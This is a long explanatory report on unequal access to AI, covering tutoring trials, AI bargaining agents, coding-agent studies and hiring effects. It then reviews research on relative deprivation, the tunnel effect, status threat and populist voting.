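In Sierra Leone, researchers randomly assigned half of 48 maths classrooms to use a tutoring feature in Google's Gemini, while the other half continued with ordinary lessons. Teachers led the sessions, which took up half of each week's maths lessons for eight weeks. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) reports that, in results covering 1,763 students, maths scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress. Stronger students gained most, so the tutor widened the gap within the classrooms that used it, even though everyone there had access. It may still have narrowed the gap between Sierra Leone and richer countries,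 where children already have more help.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Low-performing students used Khan Academy, an online learning site, with an AI tutor that coached them without giving away answers. Their maths scores rose by about 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations over a school year, roughly what Khan Academy achieves without AI. Students seldom used the tutor, and when they did, they rarely discussed maths with it in any depth. Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat, an education news site, that a keen student could use it well, but "most students don't use it that way."

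Unrestricted access to AI can hinder students' learning. *Verified, not generated* cites an earlier experiment in which students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 could get answers without working through the problems, and learned less.

The comparison between Sierra Leone and Tennessee suggests that having a teacher who makes students use the tutor may matter as much as having the tutor. If so, giving every child a free account would do little for those whose teachers don't make them use it. And a child without AI isn't always at a disadvantage, since the Tennessee tutor seems to have added little and unrestricted access to a chatbot can interfere with learning.

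### Bargaining through agents

*The Automated but Risky Game* also estimated how much a weaker agent costs its user. DeepSeek-R1, a strong model at the time, first bargained with itself, and then a weaker model replaced it on one side. Sellers with the weaker agent earned 9.5% less on average, and 14% less in the worst case. Buyers with the weaker agent paid about 2% more, or $600 on a $30,000 car. These estimates come from 39 negotiations that every pair of models completed.

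The weaker agents also made mistakes that a person on a tight budget could not afford. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of them, agreed to a price above the buyer's limit in about 12% of cases, compared with under 2% for DeepSeek-R1. But buyer agents with larger budgets bargained less hard, and the price cuts they won were nearly nine percentage points smaller with the largest budget than with the smallest. A rich buyer who tells an agent how much they can spend may therefore overpay.

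In Project Deal, the week-long trade of employees' belongings, Anthropic found that sellers with Opus got an average of $24.18 from buyers with the weaker Haiku model, but $18.63 from buyers who also had Opus. Those averages cover different items, so the comparison is rough.

Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference in that market, so AI seems to replace skill when people bargain through agents. A timid tenant could do as well as an experienced landlord if both had the same agent, but skill would do little to help a tenant whose landlord had a better agent. However, the participants could not step in once trading began, and a skilled negotiator who was allowed to might make up some of the difference.

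### From assistants to agents that do whole tasks

Most of the trials so far tested assistants that give advice or draft text. An agent does more of the work, which should make the user's own skill at it less important. But the user still has to decide what the agent should do and notice when it goes wrong, and the Kenyan trial suggests that people differ greatly in that kind of judgement.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of this question, covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. It found that users made about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. Training as a programmer mattered little. In sessions that produced code, people in software jobs succeeded 34% of the time and people in other jobs 29%, counting only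 successes backed by hard evidence, such as passing tests.

Knowledge of the subject mattered more. An accountant who has never programmed can be an expert in this sense if they know exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce. Novices' sessions succeeded 15% of the time by the strict measure, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. When a session ran into trouble, novices abandoned it without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else. A typical instruction from an expert led the agent to take 12 actions and produce 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for a novice.

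The agent thus evened out differences in coding skill but left differences in subject knowledge largely intact. Most of the advantage came from a working grasp of the subject, and mastery added little, so people who know their own jobs well could gain a lot even without technical training. Someone facing an unfamiliar legal or medical problem would be closer to a novice.

An important weakness of the study is that Claude rated both the user's expertise and the session's success from the same transcript. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user, and one sign of success was that the user confirmed the result. Confident users could score higher on both without getting better software. The study also compared people who had chosen their own tasks, although the researchers adjusted for the type and value of the work.

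Evidence on programmers conflicts even for simpler tools. Cruces and colleagues describe three field experiments with 4,867 developers, in which a coding assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% and helped less experienced developers more. They also describe an observational study of more than 160,000 developers, in which the gains were concentrated among experienced ones. The results may differ partly because experiments encourage everyone to use the tool, while in ordinary life people with more experience find better uses for it. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems*, a February 2026 review, concluded that agentic AI had no stable positive effect across settings. Agents have improved since then, so that conclusion may be out of date.

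### Young people looking for work

Productivity trials study people who already have jobs, so they can't show whether AI makes it harder to get one. In the February speech *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?*, Barr (2026) described a study of American payroll records. It found that employment had declined among early-career workers in jobs highly exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service. The decline was relative to experienced workers in the same jobs and to young workers in less exposed ones. A 2026 version of the study attributes the decline mainly to reduced hiring, not layoffs.

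In *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market*, Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues (2026) estimated how exposed 1,784 listed American companies were to AI agents by measuring how closely each company's share price moved with weekly growth in the use of agents. They then compared this exposure with the companies' 34.8 million job advertisements.

Anthropic released a much more capable version of Claude Code in September 2025. Before the release, growth in job advertisements did not differ noticeably between more and less exposed companies. In the six months after it, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with 4.73% lower growth in job advertisements. Growth was 4.54% lower for non-senior jobs, and there was no statistically significant effect for senior jobs. Advertised wages did not fall.

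Share prices measure exposure only indirectly, because investors may have expected some of these companies to struggle for reasons unrelated to agents. A company can also post fewer job advertisements without hiring fewer people. But the results fit the payroll study, which used a different method and also found the losses among people early in their careers.

In customer service, AI can narrow the gaps between workers while making it harder for new workers to get hired. An assistant that quickly brings beginners up to standard also lets the company answer the same number of calls with fewer people. If an AI agent answers the calls itself, the company may not need beginners at all. Barr notes that people who enter a weak job market can earn less for years, so even a temporary fall in hiring could do lasting harm.

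This is mostly a problem of automation, since giving a young applicant a better assistant does not bring back the job. But access to AI can affect who gets the jobs that remain. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), 1,725 recruiters in the UK and the US chose between pairs of hypothetical candidates. AI skills largely made up for being older and helped offset having less education. Recruiters who knew AI well valued these skills most, so applicants who lack them could face a larger penalty as more recruiters start using AI.

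### Barr's two scenarios

In his July speech, Barr described a scenario in which AI reduces inequality and one in which AI increases it, and said it was impossible to predict which was more likely. In the first, millions of people get tutoring, coaching and programming help that once required wealth or connections, and the least skilled workers gain most. In the second, AI eliminates jobs for less-skilled workers and young graduates, while a few companies control the best models. Most of the profits go to the owners of those companies, and firms with worse access fall steadily further behind.

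Barr thinks the outcome will depend largely on education and training, and on whether AI companies keep competing with each other. Competition keeps prices down, but the Kenyan and Tennessee trials suggest that cheap access alone would not bring about the first scenario. Training would have to teach the judgement to use AI well, which Barr emphasizes more than technical skill with the tools.

He returned to the subject in November, saying that "no one knows the degree to which the benefits will be shared," according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). AI had displaced relatively few workers so far, but it showed signs of replacing younger, less experienced ones in some sectors. Workers' share of American output had fallen to a record low of 52.8%, compared with 60% to 65% for most of the period since the Second World War. That decline began early this century, so AI can't have caused most of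 it.

AI could also narrow differences in pay without making weaker workers more capable. Barr's February speech cites research suggesting that AI may automate well-paid information work and raise the relative demand for jobs that require less education. Wages would then become more equal because some high earners had lost ground.

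## When do people feel wronged by others' advantages?

People can lose out to someone with better AI and feel no resentment, either because they never notice or because they think the other person earned the advantage. They can also resent an advantage that hasn't harmed them. Research on relative deprivation, the resentment people feel when they think they are unfairly worse off than others, tries to explain when advantages cause resentment.

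### From wartime soldiers to theories of revolt

The idea comes from surveys of American soldiers that the sociologist Samuel Stouffer directed during the Second World War. Military police were happier with their promotions than men in the Air Corps, although the Air Corps promoted people much faster. Black soldiers at camps in the segregated South were more satisfied than black soldiers at camps in the North.

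*Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation* (Pettigrew, 2015) describes Stouffer's explanation that soldiers compared themselves with the people around them. A military policeman saw other military policemen waiting just as long for promotion, while an airman stuck at the same rank knew plenty of similar men who had been promoted. Black soldiers in the South compared their lives with those of local black civilians because they never saw how soldiers lived in the North. Stouffer came up with this explanation after seeing the results and never measured relative deprivation directly, so later researchers invented hundreds of measures that often conflict.

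The British sociologist W. G. Runciman gave a more exact definition in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). People are relatively deprived of something if they lack it, see others who have it, want it, and think it feasible for them to have it. Runciman also distinguished personal from group deprivation. A paralegal who has a worse AI assistant than the paralegal at the next desk may feel personally deprived. If the same paralegal thinks law firms give paralegals worse tools than they give lawyers, the grievance is on behalf of a group. Personal deprivation should mainly affect what people do for themselves, such as looking for another job, while group deprivation should affect protest and attitudes to other groups.

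Researchers now usually call a feeling relative deprivation only if a person makes a comparison, concludes that they or their group are worse off, believes this is undeserved, and feels angry about it. Smith and Huo (2014), in *Relative Deprivation*, describe cases where one of these conditions was missing. Refuse collectors in Cambridge, Massachusetts, regularly emptied the bins of wealthy households but did not compare their own pay with those households' incomes. Poor villagers in Malawi noticed when a neighbour became richer, but they welcomed it because a richer neighbour might offer them work or help in hard times.

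People who feel they deserve better may not get angry. When a budget shortfall led to a one-year 10% pay cut for university staff in California, researchers surveyed 953 of them. Those who felt deprived and angry were the most willing to complain to the administration. Those who felt afraid wanted to leave, and those who felt sad wanted to do less work. Some were grateful that nobody had lost their job, and they accepted the cut.

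Political scientists used relative deprivation to explain revolutions. In 1962 James Davies argued that people revolt when a period of improvement falters, because they still expect their lives to keep getting better. His examples of this "J-curve" included the Russian revolution of 1917 and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Ted Gurr's *Why Men Rebel* (1970) built a general theory of political violence on the gap between what people think they are entitled to and what they think they can get.

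Other researchers found that collective violence in France between 1830 and 1960 did not follow Davies's curve, and that unemployment in Northern Ireland between 1922 and 1985 was unrelated to deaths from political violence. Pettigrew objects that these studies, like Gurr's, relied on national statistics, which cannot show how any individual felt. Unemployment can rise while the people who riot still have jobs. The objection is sound, but it also weakens Davies's own examples, which rest on the same kind of evidence. Davies also started from revolutions that had happened, so his examples cannot show how often hopes were disappointed without a revolt.

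### An index of other people's advantages

Economists often measure relative deprivation without asking anyone how they feel. Yitzhaki (1979), in *Relative Deprivation and the Gini Coefficient*, turned Runciman's definition into an index of income:

deprivation score = the sum of the amounts by which richer people's incomes exceed yours ÷ the number of people in the group

In a group of five people with incomes of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100, three are richer than the person on 20, by 10, 20 and 80. Those amounts add up to 110, and dividing by the number of people, five, gives a score of 22. If the top income doubles to 200, the amounts become 10, 20 and 180, and the score rises to 42.

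| Income | Score | Score if the top income doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 20 | 22 | 42 |
| 30 | 16 | 36 |
| 40 | 12 | 32 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

The average score before the change is 16, and the average income is 40. Dividing 16 by 40 gives 0.4, which is the group's Gini coefficient, the most common measure of income inequality. Yitzhaki proved that the average score divided by the average income always equals the Gini coefficient.

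When the top income doubles, everyone else's score on the index rises by 20, even if nobody hears about it. The formula contains only incomes, so how the richest person made the money doesn't affect the score. In Runciman's terms, the index measures whether some people lack what others have and assumes that his other conditions for feeling deprived are met. A rising score therefore shows that people have more to resent, though they may not resent it.

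The score also depends heavily on whom the researcher includes. If the person on 20 never thinks about the one on 100, the group has four members, the score is 7.5, and doubling the top income doesn't change it. *Use of the Yitzhaki Index As a Test of Relative Deprivation*, a review of health research, identifies the choice of comparison group as a major problem. One health study compared American men with richer men of the same state, race, education and age, and found that larger gaps predicted higher mortality. Nobody knows whether those men compared themselves with the people the researchers picked.

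If all five incomes double, every score on the index doubles too, although everyone can buy more. A similar index of the quality of people's AI would rise if all models improved by the same proportion, even if people with the weakest models were delighted with the improvement. The index also doesn't change for the person on 20 if the person on 100 gives 10 to the person on 40; the score stays at 22. Stouffer's findings on soldiers suggest that this is unrealistic, because people may care more when a near-equal pulls ahead than when someone far above them does.

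### How well resentment predicts behaviour

In *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation* (2012), Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues found more than 860 studies that claimed to examine relative deprivation. They kept only 210, with 186,073 participants. They excluded the others mostly because those studies had inferred how people felt from their income, education or country. The remaining studies measured outcomes ranging from depression and theft to prejudice and protest.

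On average, relative deprivation predicted these outcomes only weakly. The correlation was 0.11, 0.14 or 0.13, depending on whether the researchers averaged over studies, over separate samples or over individual statistical tests. (A correlation of 0 means that two things are unrelated, and 1 means that they move together perfectly. Squaring it gives the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for, so 0.13 is less than 2%.)

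Results were stronger when studies measured what the theory describes, by asking whether people deserved to be worse off or how they felt about it, rather than only how large a gap they saw. Results were also stronger when studies compared people at the same level as the outcome, for example by using group deprivation to predict protest.

| Tests included | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Low-quality measures of the perceived gap only, at the wrong level | 0.08 |
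| All tests | 0.13 |
| Measures that include felt injustice | 0.17 |
| Felt injustice, at the right level | 0.20 |
| Felt injustice, at the right level, with higher-quality measures | 0.23 |

Felt injustice probably matters because many people accept being worse off. An employee who thinks a colleague earned a promotion has no complaint, but would have one about the same gap if they thought the colleague got it through family connections. A popular survey question, which asks people to place themselves on a ladder between the worst and the best possible life, captures ambition as much as grievance. People do distinguish what they expect from what they think is just when asked about both, as employees at a manufacturing company did when they drew up a pay plan for each and the two differed significantly. The nine projects that asked directly about anger or resentment had an average correlation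 of 0.34, but only 2,036 participants in total.

In 26 studies that measured both income and how deprived people felt, feeling deprived correlated more strongly with the outcomes studied than income did, with an average correlation of 0.18 compared with 0.12.

The results are less clear for collective behaviour, such as strikes, petitions and riots. Measures that included felt injustice correlated with it no more strongly than measures of the perceived gap did (0.14 and 0.15 respectively). But Pettigrew reports a correlation of 0.23 for the 18 tests that combined felt injustice with group comparisons and reliable measures. So anger about one's own situation may matter little for politics unless people also feel it on behalf of a group, and even then it leaves most of the variation in collective behaviour unexplained.

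Smith and colleagues also caution that nearly all the evidence comes from surveys taken at a single time. Resentment may lead people to protest, but people can also come to see their situation as unjust after joining a protest. Correlations were similar in the 32 tests that followed people over time, which is mildly reassuring.

The effects of relative deprivation also vary by country. *Cultural Values Moderate the Impact of Relative Deprivation* (Smith, Ryan and colleagues, 2018) analysed 303 results from 31 countries and found that relative deprivation predicted outcomes, including collective action, more strongly in individualistic countries. The same gap in access to AI could therefore have different consequences in different places.

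### When others' progress brings hope

People sometimes feel better when others get ahead. The economist Albert Hirschman explained why with an analogy in *The Changing Tolerance for Income Inequality in the Course of Economic Development* (Hirschman and Rothschild, 1973). Two lanes of traffic heading the same way are stuck in a tunnel. When the right lane starts to move, drivers in the left lane cheer up because they expect their turn to come next. If only the right lane keeps moving, they suspect foul play, and eventually some of them cross the double line between the lanes.

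Hirschman used the term "tunnel effect" for people's initial good mood when others get ahead. People know little about their own future income, so when a relative or neighbour does well, they take it as a sign that they will too. Their tolerance for inequality is therefore "like a credit that falls due at a certain date", and it runs out if their own gains don't come.

Much of the supporting evidence comes from researchers who had expected to find anger. In a 1961 survey in the favelas of Rio de Janeiro, nearly half of respondents said their lives had got worse over five years, and another three in ten saw little change. Yet most also said that the growth of industry had benefited people like themselves, usually mentioning jobs that friends, acquaintances or other Brazilians had found. Studies of Mexico and Puerto Rico described similar optimism among people who had gained little.

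These surveys support the theory's claim about hope better than its claim about anger. They show that people can stay cheerful while others overtake them, but they did not follow the same people long enough to see whether they lost patience. Hirschman and Rothschild mention the Nigerian civil war and the break-up of Pakistan as disasters in countries where development seemed to be going well. Both conflicts also had regional and ethnic causes, so they are weak evidence that disappointed hope causes conflict.

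The tunnel effect could make early inequality in AI access easier to accept. Good models quickly become cheaper, and someone who sees a friend use an agent to sort out a tax problem may reasonably expect to have one soon. That hope is less reasonable when the benefit comes from having better AI than others. If a rival gets the only job on offer because they have better AI, their success doesn't mean another job is coming.

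Hirschman also described the effect in reverse. When a neighbour loses a job, people who keep theirs worry that they will be next, and they rarely enjoy being relatively better off. A worker with an excellent AI assistant may therefore become more anxious about AI after it replaces a colleague.

People whose circumstances are improving can be discontented too. Hirschman noted that those who gain wealth often resent the obstacles that still keep them from being fully accepted. AI might produce a similar grievance if an assistant lets people with little schooling do nearly the same work as graduates, but employers still insist on degrees. Those people would have a stronger reason than before to think the requirement unfair.

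### Seeing the gap

In 2015 Akihiro Nishi and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* that separated the effects of inequality from the effects of seeing it. They put 1,462 people into online networks where players could spend money to benefit their neighbours and could make or break connections. Some networks started equal and others unequal, and in some, players could see how rich their neighbours were. Networks that started unequal ended up more unequal when wealth was visible than when it was hidden. Visible wealth also reduced cooperation, the number of connections and the players' total wealth, while starting inequality alone did relatively little harm. The experiment measured behaviour in a short game, so resentment is only one possible explanation.

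People often misjudge how unequal their society is. In *Misperceiving Inequality*, Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman used surveys from many countries and found that people did only slightly better than chance at choosing the diagram that best matched their own country's income distribution. Support for redistribution and perceived conflict between rich and poor were strongly related to perceived inequality, but not to actual inequality. People could therefore come to believe that a gap in AI access was growing while it was shrinking, and their political reactions might depend on that belief.

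Spending more time on social media does not seem to make people feel more deprived, even though it may make other people's advantages more visible. In *Social media use does not increase individual-based relative deprivation*, Lilly, Sibley and Osborne used six annual surveys of 62,017 New Zealand adults between 2015 and 2020. Participants reported how many hours they had spent on social media in the past week, and whether they earned less than others and felt frustrated about it. Heavier users felt slightly more deprived, with a correlation of 0.09. But when people used social media more than usual, they did not feel more deprived that year or the next. The result was the same for men and women and for younger and older adults. The correlation may exist because people who feel deprived spend more time online, or because something else, such as a low income, leads to both.

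*They Shouldn't Be Richer Than Me* (Yan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of what people see online rather than how long they spend there. In two experiments in China, each with 150 participants, some people rated the composition of social media posts that showed off wealth, while others rated pictures of natural scenery. Those who saw the posts about wealth felt more deprived, by 0.51 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.41 in the other. In the second experiment, they were also more hostile to the rich, by 0.39 standard deviations.

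The two studies are compatible. The New Zealand survey counted an hour of looking at luxury cars on social media the same as an hour of looking at a cousin's holiday photos. A feeling that lasts an afternoon would also be hard to detect in surveys a year apart. Yan and colleagues took their measurements within minutes, so their results don't show whether the feeling lasts.

Their second experiment also asked whether participants would support an online petition calling on the authorities to investigate a rich person who had shown off large bank deposits. Seeing the wealth made participants more resentful but did not significantly change their support for the petition, which averaged 3.68 out of 7 among those who had seen it and 3.49 among the others. Participants who felt more deprived were more hostile, and the more hostile ones were more willing to back the petition, but these links are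 correlations within the experiment.

### Unequal or unfair?

People who see an inequality may still accept it. In *Why People Prefer Unequal Societies* (2017), the psychologists Christina Starmans, Mark Sheskin and Paul Bloom reviewed laboratory studies, research on children and surveys, and concluded that people object to unfairness more than to inequality itself. In many laboratory studies, participants share rewards equally, but nobody has done anything to deserve more, so an equal division is also the fair one. When some people have worked harder, adults and children tend to prefer that those people get more.

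Fair procedures can also make people accept a bad result. Smith and Huo cite research showing that fathers in child custody cases were more likely to comply with the arrangements if the court had let them state their wishes, even when they did not win custody. An employer that explains how it decides who gets the best AI may face less resentment than one that gives it to the manager's favourites, even if the same number of people go without.

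Whether a better AI assistant seems deserved may depend on how people think about help with mental work. A close parallel is drugs that healthy people take to concentrate or remember better. In 2016, Nadira Faber, Julian Savulescu and Thomas Douglas tested three possible reasons why many people find such drugs unacceptable: that the drugs are unfair to others, that users don't deserve their rewards, and that achievements with a drug are hollow. Only judgements of unfairness predicted disapproval once the researchers had accounted for the other two reasons, and these judgements explained about 36% of the variation.

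People's reactions also depend on the setting. In a 2019 study by Erin Conrad, Stacey Humphries and Anjan Chatterjee, 3,727 Americans read short stories about someone who took a drug to improve their thinking. They were more accepting when the user was an employee than when the user was a student or an athlete. One plausible reason, which would fit the distinction between relative and absolute benefits, is that exams and races rank people against each other, while a colleague who works better may help everyone in the office. People also approved more when the story compared the drug to fuel rather than steroids, so a change of metaphor can shift opinion on this subject.

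AI could be more acceptable than these drugs because it carries no comparable medical risk and is already in common use. But an assistant can do much of the work itself, which a pill cannot, so people may be quicker to say that its user did not earn the result.

### An experiment with unequal AI

In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) tested how people react when only one side has AI. They paired participants online to play one of two games and got usable answers from 484 people, nearly all in the UK. In some pairs, one player could ask a chatbot for advice, and both players knew which of them could.

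In one game, which was about trust, the first player could end the game, which gave both players 10 points, or trust the second player, who could then split 30 points equally or keep them all. In the other game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players chose at the same time whether to cooperate. Each got 20 points if both cooperated and 10 if neither did. If only one cooperated, that player got nothing and the other got 30.

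AI made no statistically significant difference to how often people cooperated in either game, but with about 50 pairs in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. In the prisoner's dilemma, 28% of players with AI cooperated, compared with 48% of players in the same role when nobody had AI.

In Shen and colleagues' trust game, players rated fairness on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 64 when nobody had AI, 67 when the first player had it and 53 when the second player had it. The second player already has the stronger position, since the first has to trust them and may end up with nothing. The ratings suggest that people mind AI most when it helps the side that already has more power, although the study did not set out to test that explanation. If this is right, people would resent a landlord having better AI than a tenant more than they would resent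 the reverse.

In the prisoner's dilemma, players without AI also rated people with AI as more competitive (0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1) than players with AI did (0.56). In the trust game, second players expected less cooperation from first players who had AI, but this result comes from only 69 people. The paper's chart is also inconsistent with its discussion about what second players expected when they had the AI themselves.

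The chatbot ran on Llama 3 8B, a small model even then, and the players who consulted it followed its advice about two-thirds of the time. A stronger model and higher stakes might provoke stronger feelings. On the other hand, the researchers told every player who had AI and who didn't, which rarely happens in ordinary life.

### Would people resent someone else's better AI?

Access to AI is much harder to see than a large house. A tenant can't tell from a landlord's letter which model drafted it, and a rejected job applicant usually can't tell how the successful one prepared. In Project Deal, Anthropic's market for employees' belongings, people with a weaker AI agent rated their deals as fair as everyone else did. Hidden advantages like these can do harm without causing resentment, because nobody makes the comparison.

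However, the advantage can become visible suddenly. If a news report showed that an insurer uses a far better agent than its customers can get, thousands of people might become suspicious about their past rejected claims. They could also blame AI for losses it did not cause. Such mistakes would make people's anger depend less on the actual gap, as misperceptions of income inequality do.

Free versions could either reduce resentment or increase it. Someone with a free assistant that answers most of their questions may never want a better one, in which case Runciman's conditions are not met. But free users also learn what AI can do, and a message that they have reached their limit and can pay for more reminds them that others have better access. A loose parallel is an American housing programme that gave some families vouchers to leave poor neighbourhoods. A decade later, the sons of families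 who moved had more depression and conduct problems than the sons of those who did not. Smith and Huo suggest that the boys had begun to compare themselves with richer neighbours, although moving can upset children for other reasons.

Runciman's requirement that people believe they could feasibly have what they lack also helps explain who complains. The writer O'Malley, who can afford most things he wants but keeps running out of tokens, knows what more AI would do for him and can imagine having it. A farmer who lives on $5 a day and has never used an agent loses far more by going without, but may feel no resentment. Pettigrew similarly notes that in protest movements, the better-off members of a disadvantaged group are often more active than the worst-off, partly because they have more contact with people who have more.

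It is also unclear whom people would compare themselves with. AI companies' staff may have the most powerful models, but if people behave like Stouffer's soldiers, few will compare themselves with them. They are more likely to notice a colleague whose employer pays for a better plan, a classmate with a private AI tutor, or the other side in a lawsuit. National statistics on access would miss most of these comparisons. A survey could capture them better by asking whether people like the respondent have worse AI than others, whether they deserve it, and how angry the respondent feels about it.

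Much of the resentment over unequal access to AI would probably stay personal. An employee who envies a colleague's subscription can buy one, ask the boss for one or look for another job, and none of these is a political act. Political demands are more likely if people see the gap as a disadvantage to a group they belong to, such as speakers of a language that the models handle badly, or pupils at state schools whose rivals at private schools have better AI tutors. Subscription plans alone don't create such groups, since a free user can quickly become a paying one. The grievance would last longer where the gap follows a division that people already care about.

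## Does losing social status change how people vote?

Subjective social status is where people place themselves on the social ladder. The International Social Survey Programme asks people in many countries to place themselves on a ten-point scale between the bottom and the top of society. *The Politics of Social Status* (Gidron and Hall, 2017) treats the answer as a measure of how much respect people think they get from others.

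Status anxiety, the fear of losing other people's respect, is different from poverty. A clerk on a steady wage may feel it when people at the office start to value other skills, while someone who has always been poor may have little standing to lose. Because status is a ranking, people can lose status without becoming poorer if enough others rise. A worker with a weak AI assistant might therefore earn as much as before but lose standing as colleagues with better assistants pull ahead.

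### Men without degrees and the populist right

Gidron and Hall argue that many working-class men vote for the populist right because economic and cultural changes have together lowered their social standing. Secure, decently paid jobs for people without degrees have become scarcer, and society has come to value skill more than hard work. Women and ethnic minorities have gained standing over the same period, which can feel like a loss to men whose self-respect depended on ranking above them. Populist right parties, which combine ethnic nationalism with attacks on a supposedly corrupt elite, offer these men national pride, outsiders to blame and a way to punish whoever is in charge.

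In 2009 survey data from 15 European countries, people who placed themselves lower on a ladder of social status were more likely to have voted for a populist right party. Gidron and Hall say that moving from medium-high to medium-low status raises the predicted probability of doing so from about 6% to about 11%, but their regression results suggest a smaller effect. Among people with the same occupation, education, income and other characteristics, each step down the ladder adds 0.4 percentage points, or about 3.6 points over the nine steps from top to bottom. In that comparison, neither income nor unemployment was clearly related to the vote. People educated beyond secondary school were 3.7 points less likely to vote for the populist right.

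Gidron and Hall expected support to be highest a few steps above the bottom, among people who still had some standing to defend, but they found less of this than they had predicted. *Threats to social status and support for far right political parties*, a review from the American research centre Equitable Growth, still describes the core supporters as people who think they have something to lose.

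The group the theory is about lost status over time. Gidron and Hall compared the self-ranked social status of men aged 30 to 65 who had no more than a secondary education to the average for their country. In ten of 12 countries, these men ranked themselves lower relative to that average in the most recent survey than around 1990. Women with the same schooling rose relative to these men in every country, and by 2014 the women's self-ranking was higher than the men's in five countries, including Germany and the United States.

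It is harder to show that the fall in status changed votes. Each survey sampled different people, so the data can't show whether the men who lost status were the ones who switched parties. Only four countries had enough data to compare groups. In those countries, the groups whose status had fallen most were more likely to vote for the populist right, but the relationship was not statistically significant.

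Feeling less respected may not push everyone to the right. Equitable Growth's *Populist voters feel a sense of loss that is reshaping democracies* describes research in which Europeans rated their finances, political power and social status today and as they were 25 years ago. Those who felt they had lost ground were more likely to support populist parties. Voters on the right mostly felt a loss of political power, while those on the left were more likely to feel less respected.

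### Workers who keep their jobs but fear decline

*The Declining Middle* (Kurer, 2020) followed the same routine workers over time in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. These are workers, such as clerks and machine operators, whose tasks follow set rules and are therefore easier to automate. A summary from the Institute for the Future of Work describes their support for the populist right as an attempt to hold on to their status rather than a response to actual hardship.

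An earlier version of Kurer's paper compared workers who stayed in routine jobs with workers who left them, giving some people more weight so that the two groups were similar on the characteristics the surveys measured. Support for conservative and right-wing populist parties faded when people left routine work, whether they moved to something better or worse. If hardship had been the main cause, support should have persisted among those who ended up worse off. However, people who left may have differed in ways the surveys didn't measure, such as how hopeful they were.

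*The Declining Middle* suggests that people can react politically while they still have their jobs, which makes it relevant to AI. *Who Is Left Behind?* captures being overtaken more directly, because it measures a person's position in the income distribution, which can fall even when their pay rises. If a technician gets a 3% raise while everyone just below them gets 15%, the technician has more money but may drop several places. The study finds that this loss of economic status, as distinct from worsening finances, drives support for the populist radical right. But the measure doesn't show whether the others got ahead through better tools, stronger unions or luck.

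### The dispute over the 2016 US election

After Donald Trump won the 2016 presidential election, researchers argued over whether his voters had been worried about money or about status. The political scientist Diana Mutz concluded in 2018 that status threat explained the vote and economic hardship did not. She had data on the same voters from 2012 and 2016, so she could compare changes in their political choices with changes in their finances and opinions. Annenberg School for Communication's *Fear of Losing Status, Not Economic Hardship, Drove Voters* reports her finding that socially dominant groups backed the candidate who most emphasised restoring past hierarchies. The threat she described was to the standing of a group, such as white Americans, whereas the ladder question asks people about their own standing.

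Following the same voters over time rules out some explanations. A person's upbringing, for instance, did not change between 2012 and 2016, so it can't by itself explain why their vote changed. But this method does not always show which change came first. Someone who began to support Trump for other reasons could have adopted his views on trade and China afterwards.

The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data and disagreed with her. He argued in *Status Threat, Material Interests, and the 2016 Presidential Vote* (2018) that her other source of data, a survey taken at a single time, could not show how much each motive mattered. *Does “status threat” explain the 2016 presidential vote?* (2018) quotes him as calling material interests and status threat "deeply entangled" in that survey.

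Part of the problem is that the same survey answer can mean several things. A voter who sees China as a threat may be afraid of losing a factory job or may resent the decline of American dominance. As the political scientist Morris Fiorina (2024) put it, "one woman's cultural variable may be another man's economic variable." Political Violence at Glance's *What We Talk About When We Talk About Status* suggests a third possibility, that the voter fears a war.

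Mutz (2018), in *Response to Morgan*, asked whether material self-interest or status threat had motivated Trump's supporters. Her data seriously weaken the simplest economic explanation, that people turned to Trump because they had personally become poorer. They are less useful for ruling out fears about future jobs or the effects of trade. Motives will be similarly hard to separate in surveys about AI, since a person who wants to slow AI down may be worried about wages, status or safety.

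### Robots, computers and votes

Studies of particular technologies can say more about cause, because a technology arrives at different times in different places. Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2021), in *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right*, studied voters in 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015. They estimated each person's exposure roughly as follows:

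exposure = how easy it is to automate the jobs the person would probably have had × how fast their country is adopting robots

The "probable" jobs are based on a person's characteristics and the jobs that were common before the robots arrived. Suppose a man with little schooling would have had a 70% chance of factory work, with an automation score of 0.8, and a 30% chance of service work, with a score of 0.2. His average is 0.62. A graduate in the same town with a 10% chance of factory work and a 90% chance of service work would average 0.26, so the same increase in robots would expose the less-schooled man more than twice as much. The measure doesn't use people's current jobs because a man who lost his factory job to a robot and now drives a van would look unexposed.

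People with more exposure to robots were more likely to support the radical right, even when the researchers controlled for other causes, including hostility to immigrants and status threat. But controlling for status threat may hide part of the effect. If robots make people fear losing status, and that fear changes their vote, then comparing only people with equal fear leaves out this part of the robots' effect on voting.

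Governments that protect industrial jobs might affect both robot adoption and votes. To deal with problems like this, *We Were The Robots* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2019), an earlier version of the study, predicted each country's robot adoption from adoption in other countries. This strengthens the case that robots caused the change in votes, though a shock that hit the same industries everywhere, such as cheap imports, could still distort the result. People more exposed to automation also felt worse off, were less satisfied with democracy and felt less able to influence politics. In PsyPost's *Exposure to automation boosts support for the radical right, study finds*, Stanig said he suspected the decline of trade unions partly explained why the reaction took a right-wing form.

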